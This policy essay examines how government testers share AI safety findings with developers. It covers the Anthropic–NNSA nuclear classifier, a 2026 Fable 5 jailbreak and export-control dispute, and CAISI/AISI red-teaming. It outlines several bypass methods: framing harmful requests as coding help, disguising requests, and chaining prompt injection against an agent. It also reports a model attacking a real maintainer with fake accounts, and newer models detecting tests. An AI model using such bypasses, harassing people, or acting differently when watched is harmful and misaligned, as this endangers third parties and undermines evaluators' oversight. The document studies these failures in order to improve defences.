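A cleared liaison can read a secret but usually can't pass it on. Officials can get around this by building the secret into a tool, so the people who run the tool never have to read the secret. The best-documented example in AI is a filter that Anthropic developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons. The filter looks for conversations in which someone may be seeking help to build a nuclear weapon.

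### A year of secret tests

The partnership began in February 2024, according to Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4. Testing started in April. NNSA staff tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. They worked in a Top Secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in one before. The company used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use.

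The testers needed a secure environment because an expert's question to the model can reveal what matters in a weapon design, and a correct answer may contain Restricted Data. Anthropic ran no nuclear evaluations of its own and relied on NNSA's.

In return, NNSA gave Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance". A company might learn from these roughly how worried to be, but not which questions produced the worst answers. If the exchange had stopped there, the engineers would have had very little to build a filter from.

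### From findings to a list of indicators

After a year of testing, the two sides began working on a safeguard. NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation may be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. In a technical post from August 2025, Anthropic wrote that NNSA drew on the red-teaming for the list and prepared it at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive. Marina Favaro, who leads the company's national security policy, told WIRED that the list was controlled but not classified, presumably meaning that it was controlled unclassified information.

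This meant the engineers could put the list on their ordinary computers, discuss it with colleagues and write code from it.

An indicator can be less secret than the finding behind it. Suppose testers found that Claude had correctly explained one difficult step in making a weapon component. Releasing that finding would confirm that the explanation was right, which could help someone who had several explanations and didn't know which to trust. An indicator could instead flag any detailed question about making that component. Outsiders probably already know that the component matters, so the indicator reveals much less.

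The experts can also make an indicator broader than the secret it protects. If the indicator covers the whole component, nobody can tell from it which step worried the experts. But a broader indicator will also flag more students and historians, so NNSA and Anthropic had to trade secrecy against false alarms. The list of indicators is not public, so outsiders can't see how they balanced the two.

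### Building and checking the filter

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, as an email spam filter does. A classifier typically gives each text a score and flags anything above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous conversations but also flags more harmless ones.

The team then had to test the filter without either side handing over its data, because NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They used synthetic prompts, which are invented messages that stand in for real ones. NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate several hundred more, some dangerous and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.

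Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA. The agency's experts checked whether the scores matched the right labels, "harmful" or "benign". Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the cycle.

This is a clever way to use cleared experts, because they can draw on everything they know and reply with a single word. If the classifier passes a prompt that NNSA calls harmful, an engineer can reproduce the error at her own desk and work on it without knowing why the experts consider the prompt dangerous. The label confirms only that the conversation deserves attention, not that any technical claim in the prompt is true.

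Labels can still leak information. If the company submitted twenty versions of a prompt that differed by one detail, and the label changed on the eleventh, it would learn which detail the experts cared about. NNSA could guard against this by refusing to label some prompts, or by labelling all twenty harmful. Anthropic has not published how many rounds there were or how often NNSA disagreed with it.

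### What 96% accuracy means

Anthropic announced the filter on 21 August 2025. In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, labelling 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* notes that it let through the other 5.2% of harmful prompts.

These three percentages reveal the make-up of the test. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so if h is the harmful share of the test set:

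0.052 × h = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038

That gives h ≈ 0.73, so almost three quarters of the prompts were harmful. With a little over 300 prompts, the test would have included roughly 220 harmful ones and 80 benign ones, and the classifier would have missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones. On a test split evenly between harmful and benign prompts, the same classifier would have scored 97.4%, so the headline accuracy depends partly on the mix of prompts that Anthropic chose.

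The mix matters far more in real use, where almost every conversation is harmless. Suppose that people have a million conversations with Claude and that ten of them are dangerous. (Both numbers are invented.) With detection rate d, false-alarm rate f and dangerous share p, the share of flags that are right is:

d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here d is 0.948 and p is 0.00001, so the filter should catch nine or ten of the dangerous conversations. The number of harmless conversations it also flags depends almost entirely on f.

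| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3.6% | About 36,000 | About 1 in 3,800 |

The published test found no false alarms in 80 benign prompts, but that is too few prompts to tell these rows apart. A filter that wrongly flags 3.6% of benign prompts would make no errors on 80 of them about one time in twenty, and one that wrongly flags 0.1% would do so more than nine times in ten. To show with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms, and those prompts would have to resemble what people actually ask.

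Accuracy is almost useless as a measure here. A program that never flagged anything would classify 999,990 of the million conversations correctly, an accuracy of 99.999%, but would miss all ten dangerous ones.

The 94.8% may also not hold against a careful adversary. The test prompts were based on NNSA's examples and the classifier on NNSA's list, so both probably reflect the same assumptions about what a dangerous question looks like. Anthropic also revised the classifier after seeing its mistakes, and didn't specify whether the final figures came from new prompts. A classifier usually does better on prompts that were already used to correct it.

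### The filter on real conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The company described this as monitoring, and a flag could lead to further review. It did not publish what share of traffic the classifier covered. If the share was a tenth, for instance, the classifier would have caught fewer than one in ten dangerous conversations, however accurate it was.

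The classifier produced no false positives on the synthetic conversations, but it did on real ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it wrongly flagged some conversations about the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step called hierarchical summarisation, which has more context because it reviews many flagged conversations together.

Reviewing flagged conversations in a second step can help a lot when dangerous ones are rare. In the invented example with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, suppose the review clears 99 of every 100 false alarms and keeps all the dangerous conversations. That leaves about 10 false alarms and nine or ten dangerous conversations, so roughly half the remaining flags are right and a person could read them all in an afternoon. The first filter can therefore be fairly crude if the review is good.

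The best evidence that the classifier caught anything comes from Anthropic's own red team. Its members were attacking Claude as part of their routine work, unaware that the classifier was running, and it flagged their prompts as potentially harmful. A blind test is stronger evidence than one whose participants know what is being tested, but Anthropic published no count of attempts or misses. The prompts were also deliberately concerning, which may make them easier to catch than those of someone posing as an engineering student. Anthropic reported no case of a real user trying to build a weapon, though it might have chosen not to disclose one.

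### What remains secret

Neither NNSA nor Anthropic published the red-team findings. Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests, but the Claude Opus 4 system card confirms that the company doesn't publish the results.

The same document contains much more detail on biological weapons than on nuclear ones. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those using only basic internet resources. Anthropic also published the thresholds it used, and readers can debate whether the trial was realistic. The document has only one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risks, with no scores, so readers can't tell whether Claude knew less about nuclear weapons than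 they could learn in a good library or enough to concern a weapons designer.

It is also impossible to tell whether the filter covers NNSA's most alarming findings. The agency could list only what it was willing to release. If the most alarming result involved a fact so sensitive that even a broad indicator would hint at it, the experts would have had to leave that result out, and the filter would miss it. They may have covered everything by making the indicators broad enough. Anthropic probably doesn't know whether they did, because it received only high-level metrics and the list.

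The accuracy figure doesn't show how well the classifier covers the secret conversations. NNSA checked the labels on prompts that both sides could see, and as far as Anthropic has described, nobody tested the classifier on the conversations themselves. NNSA could do that without releasing any of them by running the finished classifier inside its Top Secret environment on the transcripts that worried its testers most, then publishing only the share it caught. Outsiders would learn more about the classifier's coverage from that percentage than from all the synthetic prompts.

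### The critics and the replies

In October 2025, Matthew Gault reported outside researchers' views of the filter in WIRED. The harshest critic was Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group. She argued that if Anthropic had not trained Claude on sensitive nuclear material, the model would do badly on weapons questions however good the testers were, so a reassuring result wouldn't show that they had asked the right questions. She thought a classifier built on such a result and on common nuclear knowledge would be inadequate.

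This is a good argument against treating the tests as proof that Claude was safe. It is a weaker argument against the list, because NNSA's experts know which topics are dangerous without testing a chatbot. But outsiders can't tell how much of the list came from that expertise and how much from watching Claude 3 and 3.5 Sonnet. The more of it came from the tests, the sooner it will go out of date, because a much stronger model might help with a weapon in ways that those two never could, such as working through a long calculation in steps that each look like homework.

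Khlaaf also questioned whether largely unregulated companies should have access to such sensitive government data. The arrangement largely addresses her concern, since it was designed to give Anthropic an unclassified list and keep the weapons data at NNSA. The concern would be more serious if the list were detailed enough for a stolen copy to help a weapons programme, which is presumably why its distribution is controlled.

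She also complains more broadly, in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, that Anthropic has always paid too much attention to possible future catastrophes and too little to the harm chatbots do now. Anthropic told WIRED that it deliberately builds safeguards like this one ahead of the risk. That seems reasonable for a filter that bothers few users, but it doesn't excuse the lack of evidence about how well the filter works.

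Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists took a milder view in the same article. Current models didn't worry him much in most cases, but he thought it prudent to prepare because nobody knew what future models would be able to do in five years. He objected mainly to the secrecy, which made it hard to judge what the filter had achieved, and wanted Anthropic to say more about the danger it had in mind.

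Some nuclear security experts doubt that knowledge is an attacker's main obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, held workshops in 2025 with a research centre in Vienna. Its summary, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), identifies access to high-quality nuclear material as the main bottleneck. If that is right, a conversation the filter misses matters less than it would for a weapon made from ordinary supplies. But the workshops covered only the theft of material and the sabotage of facilities. They left out weapons development because the experts thought it would be hard to make progress on it without highly classified information, so their conclusions are not evidence of how much Claude could help a weapon designer.

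A classifier trained to recognise weapons development could easily miss requests that would help someone break into a nuclear plant. Someone planning a break-in might ask Claude to piece together the plant's layout from public documents, or to write a convincing email to a guard, and neither request needs any weapons physics.

### Other companies and the dispute with Washington

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose other members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool, but there is no public sign that any has. The forum's January 2026 update mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's post as an example. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes plans for shared threat models, tests and safeguards, but does not report that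 any company has adopted the filter.

Companies may have adopted the filter without announcing it, since the forum publishes nuclear material only after experts have reviewed it. They may also have built something similar themselves. Copying the method is harder than copying the code, because a company with different users and a different model would want NNSA to check its labels too. The forum hopes to design nuclear security tests that need no sensitive or classified information. With such tests, its members wouldn't have to rely on NNSA, but they would also lose the benefit of its classified knowledge.

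Anthropic's access to the NNSA came into doubt in 2026. The company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance, and on 27 February the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). A week later, an NNSA spokesperson confirmed that the Energy Department was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and uses (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's model Mythos 5 because of the same dispute (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026).

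It is unclear whether NNSA still tests Claude. The filter can run without the agency, but Anthropic needs new tests and labels to find out what the filter has started to miss. The agency is better equipped for such tests than it was in 2024. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for Secret and Restricted Data, built with Amazon. The agency could presumably host models there if a developer agreed.

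### What may carry over to cyber and biology

The nuclear filter benefited from a subject that changes slowly. The physics of a nuclear weapon is the same as it was decades ago, so a list of dangerous topics written in 2025 should still be mostly right in 2030, even if the models have changed. A list of dangerous cyber requests would age much faster. Once a manufacturer repairs a flaw, an indicator naming it is less useful, and attackers move on to other flaws. Until the repair, the indicator may reveal the secret, because flagging questions about one part of a port controller suggests that the part has a flaw.

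It also helped that few people have a good reason to ask a commercial chatbot how to design a nuclear weapon. Those who do that work legally have government computers for it. NNSA could therefore hide the details behind broad indicators with little inconvenience to ordinary users. In cyber security, by contrast, a defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find the flaw in the same piece of code. A list of topics can't separate them, because they differ only in who they are and whether they have permission.

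Biology is somewhere in between. Some knowledge about known pathogens is dangerous in itself, so a list of indicators suits it, and developers can learn a lot from unclassified tests. Advanced research is harder to filter, because the same request could come from someone developing a vaccine or a weapon. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, with new classifiers that restrict frontier biological research. According to the two models' system card, Anthropic put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and would improve precision later. When a classifier is triggered in Anthropic's own apps, a Claude Opus model answers instead. The company was also setting up a programme to give vetted researchers access to Mythos 5's biological abilities, which meant screening people as well as questions, something the nuclear filter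 didn't need to do.

The repeated feedback should be the easiest part to copy, because it requires only that cleared experts label unclassified examples. The NSA could do this for the developer of the invented model Alder 4, whose filter read what users typed but not the files they uploaded. If the developer sent the NSA mock requests, some with uploaded files, and the NSA marked the ones with files as harmful, the developer's engineers would see that the filter had passed them all. They would find the flaw without anyone declassifying it, but only if someone at the company had thought to include files.

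## What a developer must be told to fix a model

One-word labels were enough to correct Anthropic's nuclear filter, but they don't help when testers find a weakness that nobody at the company has thought of. The engineers then need a description detailed enough to reproduce it.

### The engineer's list

To fix a fault, an engineer needs five things from whoever found it. The examples below use Alder 4, the invented model with a blind spot for uploaded files.

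| What she needs | Alder 4 example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A way to reproduce the failure | A harmful request inside an uploaded file, with the number of attempts and successes | She may find a different hole and repair that one |
| Model version and settings | Version of 4 May, safeguards on, uploads allowed | She may test a copy that doesn't have the fault |
| Severity against other models | Whether weaker public models solve the same tasks | She can't tell whether to work through the night or wait for the next update |
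| How general the weakness is | Whether it works with every file type and on every subject | She blocks one file type and leaves the others open |
| A retest | The testers attack the repaired filter and report back | Nobody knows whether the repair worked |

Failures are harder to reproduce in a model than in ordinary software because model outputs are partly random. If an attack works 5% of the time, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing it work, and may well close the bug report. So she needs the success rate as well as the request. The rate also determines how much testing a repair needs. To be 95% confident that the attack now works less than 5% of the time, she has to see it fail 59 times in a row.

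Test settings can also mislead the developer. When Claude Fable 5 hands a blocked request to an Opus model, the user gets a notice, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A tester whose script ignored that notice could blame Fable for something Opus wrote.

There is no agreed way to rate severity. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the think tank CNAS, would rate a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it keeps working in long conversations and agentic work, how dangerous the resulting answers are, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale with similar criteria. It starts with capability gain, meaning how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what his existing tools allow. If the gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is classed as informational.

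The severity of a finding depends on its date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same behaviour scores zero for severity.

Testers could pass on most of the list without revealing secrets. If they get past a filter while attacking a replica of a port, they can often use the same method on harmless public code and send the developer the result. The comparison with other models is harder to share if it uses classified scores, though testers could run a second comparison on the public code.

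### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

The order that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 is a good test of this list because many of the details became public within days.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cyber security programme. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had helped to test Fable beforehand and approved its release.

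Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable too, and its researchers found a way past the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models.

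At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the agency confirmed that the safeguards could fail.

On Friday the government demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

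The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The letter didn't order a shutdown, but the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

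### What the letter said and left out

Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the licence requirement and describes the threatened criminal and civil penalties, but reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the same letter gave as a reason the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. Both reports can be correct if the letter named a danger without giving evidence for it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible, and expresses doubt that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export.

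Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak. The company had also read a written report, which it believed was the basis for the order.

That report came from Amazon. Anthropic shared it with Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who described it in the security firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models software with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused when asked directly to look for security problems, but cooperated when the researchers presented the work as ordinary programming help. They then converted its output by hand into scripts for testing the repairs. In one case, according to Anthropic, Fable wrote code that showed how to exploit a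 flaw.

| What engineers need | From the government by the evening of 12 June, on Anthropic's account | From Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | A spoken outline | The code, the requests and the later steps |
| Version and settings | The names of two models | Which models the researchers tested |
| Severity against other models | A "national security threat", with no comparison | Tests of Mythos and Opus as well as Fable |
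| How general it is | Nothing specific | Results on both known and planted flaws |
| Retest | A demand to fix it, with no published test for a successful fix | Nothing |

The report gave Anthropic's engineers something to work on, but it came from Amazon, an investor, and they had to infer that it described what the government wanted them to fix. If Amazon had gone only to the Treasury, the engineers would have started with only a spoken outline and a deadline.

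### Two accounts of a refusal

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a partner trusted by both sides had reported the jailbreak, and officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government "reluctantly" issued the order. He argued that a jailbreak giving access to a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition. He also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

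Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that another official said Anthropic's response had destroyed trust. Several sources said the government had warned the company that Fable would be the first test of the new executive order. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico report that the controls were a last resort after hours of begging. Officials reportedly felt that Amazon's findings were enough "proof" of a threat.

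People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. They told reporters that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and offered no details of the threat. They said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. But an administration official told Axios that talks had already gone on for hours early that day.

Outsiders can't tell who refused what without a record of the calls, but both accounts could be sincere. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple, that other models could do the same things, and that it showed no flaw in Fable's safeguards. An engineer might see that as an assessment of severity, while an official who had just asked for a fix could easily take it as a refusal. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had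 moved to fix the problem or pause access, instead of dismissing it as isolated.

The administration has a point about the pause, because Anthropic hardly needed details to take the model offline for a weekend. But the model had a huge number of users, and Anthropic faced a 90-minute deadline and had read the report without finding it alarming. The company argued that if every such report led to a withdrawal, no leading developer could release anything.

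The two sides also seem to have measured different things. Anthropic looked at what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable. It later found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken to technical staff involved, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

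Officials were more worried about the capabilities of the model behind the filter. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, a flaw in Fable's filter matters more than the same flaw in a weaker model's filter, even if the first people to exploit it obtain nothing significant.

To settle this, testers would have to use the technique on tasks that only Mythos can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. Fox Business, citing administration officials, reports that Amazon and the five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. The government has published no evidence for this, and Moussouris's description of Amazon's report doesn't support it. But she read only that report, and the other companies may have found something worse.

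### Whether the finding was classified

Amazon's finding was almost certainly not classified. Amazon produced it and gave it to another private company, which passed it to Moussouris, an outside consultant, who wrote about it on her website. Receiving a copy would not have given the government the ownership or control that the 2009 secrecy order requires. No public account mentions a classification marking on the report or an attempt to make Moussouris take her article down.

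Officials do seem to have disliked her involvement, but the reported complaint was about her politics, not a leak of secrets. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic had made the dispute worse by consulting someone the administration considered a "radical Democrat".

Lutnick's letter wasn't classified either, as far as anyone has reported. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence. Such letters are confidential, but executives at the company can read them without a security clearance, and Bloomberg published this one four days later.

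The NSA's check is the only part that may have been classified. Neither its written results nor their classification marking is public. If the agency found something worse than Amazon did, officials might have had a secret reason for their alarm that they couldn't explain over the phone. Their conduct is consistent with that, but also with their having simply acted in haste.

The case is therefore an example of a national-security order with little detail, rather than a failed declassification. No reviewer had to remove a source or a test item from Amazon's report before engineers could read it. On the public evidence, secrecy rules would not have stopped officials from naming the report, confirming that it was their concern and sending Anthropic a one-page list of the changes they wanted.

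The jailbreak may not have been officials' only concern. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out, as Anthropic gave more organisations access to Mythos. If officials were mainly worried about who had Mythos, even the best possible filter for Fable would not have satisfied them, and engineers could not have guessed that from the request to fix a jailbreak.

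### The repair and the end of the controls

Anthropic's senior technical staff arrived in Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the national cyber director, the White House science office, a Treasury official and the NSA took part in the technical talks. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Press reports suggested that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible with any current model.

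A repair was more realistic. Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and that in the remaining cases the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. However, the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Moussouris had predicted a similar result, arguing that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" because defenders need the same help, and that any attempt would make the model worse at defence. The 99% figure shows that Anthropic could block the technique, but not that she was wrong about the harm to defence. Anthropic published neither the number of attempts behind that figure nor the increase in false alarms. The figure also covers only the technique in the report, and an attacker who reads about the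 repair will try a variation.

Anthropic says that researchers from CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is the closest thing in the public record to the retest on the engineer's list, but the account comes from the company whose safeguards passed, and it gives no scores. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, its view seems at odds with the decision to restrict the model.

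It is also unclear whose assessment the decision was based on. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that the letter had not gone through, and did not need, the review by other departments that licence applications get.

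On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. In his letter, he mentioned "significant progress" and appropriate safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

Lutnick withdrew the controls based on his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. It was unclear which changes had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW and Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman at Reuters. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if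 circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

So the next developer to receive such a letter will know that a new classifier and a set of promises were enough once, but not what block rate would satisfy officials, on which requests, or how many false alarms they would accept in return. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test other companies' models, rate the severity and decide what to disclose. That would cover nearly everything on the list. But if the NSA did most of the work in a classified environment, the results might be harder to pass on than Amazon's report was.

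### Fuller disclosure in 2025

CAISI and UK AISI had shown the year before that government testers could give developers much more. OpenAI described the work in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws harmless. CAISI then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent through the material it reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the agent's computer and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in.

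OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. The working demonstration was probably decisive, because it changed the engineers' minds about how serious the flaws were and showed them where to look. The attack also succeeded 50% of the time, so they could see it work after a few tries.

UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse over several months and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI gave the testers early versions of its safeguards, versions of its models that don't refuse requests, and the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. With that access, testers could work out which layer of the safeguards had failed, and OpenAI could respond by changing the product, retraining a filter or enforcing its rules more strictly against accounts.

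Anthropic described a similar experience in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Testers from the two institutes found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that its filters missed them. One worked so broadly that Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking only that disguise. An engineer who had received only a working example might have blocked just that example.

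These accounts come from the companies, which had good reasons to present the partnerships as a success and chose which weaknesses to mention. The developers also cooperated with the tests, which involved no classified material as far as the accounts show. Still, the accounts show what an official can achieve by sending engineers a working example. The ChatGPT Agent flaws took one business day to fix, while Fable was offline for more than two weeks, although some of that time was spent negotiating export controls and training a classifier.

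### The paired reports of October 2026

Sometimes the fault is in the model's own behavior, so the developer can't fix it by patching a filter. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cyber test of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

Both sides published their investigations in October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replaying the scenario with changes. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This is useful to an engineer because it suggests that the model wasn't simply confused about whether the target was real,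 so better labelling of test environments would probably not have fixed the problem.

The institute also tried newer Claude models, which attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks may therefore come partly from better behaviour and partly from better detection of tests, and a developer would need further experiments to separate the two.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Because there are two reports, readers can compare the tester's account with the developer's. They can't do this for the safeguards that CAISI checked in June. Publication took about three months, but a developer can start working on a finding before the public sees it.

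### How the government decides whether to report software flaws

The United States already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a company about a weakness in its product. When an agency such as the NSA discovers a software flaw that isn't publicly known, it can tell the vendor, who will repair it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. "Equities" here means the agencies' competing interests in the flaw.

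The White House published the current charter in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, and other agencies have five business days to say whether they have an interest. If they can't agree, a board with members from intelligence, defence and civilian departments decides. The members consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, what the government could gain by exploiting it, and what would happen to American companies and alliances if the public learned that officials had known about it. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the agency should tell the vendor within seven business days where possible. Each year the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

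The charter also allows compromises. Officials can advise some organisations on protecting themselves without revealing the flaw, or inform the vendor indirectly. For Alder 4, a similar compromise might be to suggest that the developer test every route by which text reaches the model.

The government publishes few figures on how many flaws it discloses. The intelligence director's office reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that the board had considered in earlier years and now decided to release. The report doesn't give the number withheld, so nobody outside the government can calculate a disclosure rate. In 2015, before the current charter, the NSA said that it had historically released more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, counting only products made or used in the United States.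 The remainder included some that vendors had fixed before the agency told them. A percentage also counts trivial and devastating flaws equally, and an intelligence agency presumably most wants to keep the devastating ones.

Even so, a similar process for AI would improve on "as appropriate", the executive order's only standard for sharing classified cyber assessments with developers. It would give officials a deadline, a list of interests to weigh and a duty to reconsider. The case for disclosure is also stronger for AI models in one respect. The NSA may keep a software flaw secret in order to use it, but it has little need for a jailbreak of an American model when the developer will provide a copy with the safeguards turned off.

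The existing process probably doesn't cover jailbreaks, though. Its charter excludes some kinds of misuse of a product's ordinary features, and many jailbreaks fit that description. The process is also designed for flaws that can be repaired. If the NSA finds that Alder 4 is very good at attacking ports, the model is working as designed, and the developer can restrict or retrain it but can't correct a faulty line of code. Closing a hole in a filter may mean refusing more honest users, as Anthropic found with Fable, so someone has to decide how many refusals the repair is worth.

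A software flaw usually has an obvious vendor to tell, but a jailbreak may work on a dozen companies' models. If the NSA tells only one of those companies, the other companies' users stay exposed. Telling every developer reveals the technique to many more people, including some at companies whose filters it doesn't affect.

A vendor that hears from the NSA about a flaw in its operating system normally gets time to repair it and doesn't expect to lose the product immediately. After June 2026, an AI developer has to consider that a report of a jailbreak may come with an export order. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to dispute the severity before its engineers have tried to reproduce the fault, and companies that test their partners' models have a reason to hesitate before mentioning a problem to an official.

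Once a developer has the details, it can protect every user of a model it runs on its own servers without waiting for them to install an update. It can do almost nothing about a model whose weights people have already downloaded, because they can keep using the flawed version or remove the safeguards themselves.

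## Regulators and operators without clearances

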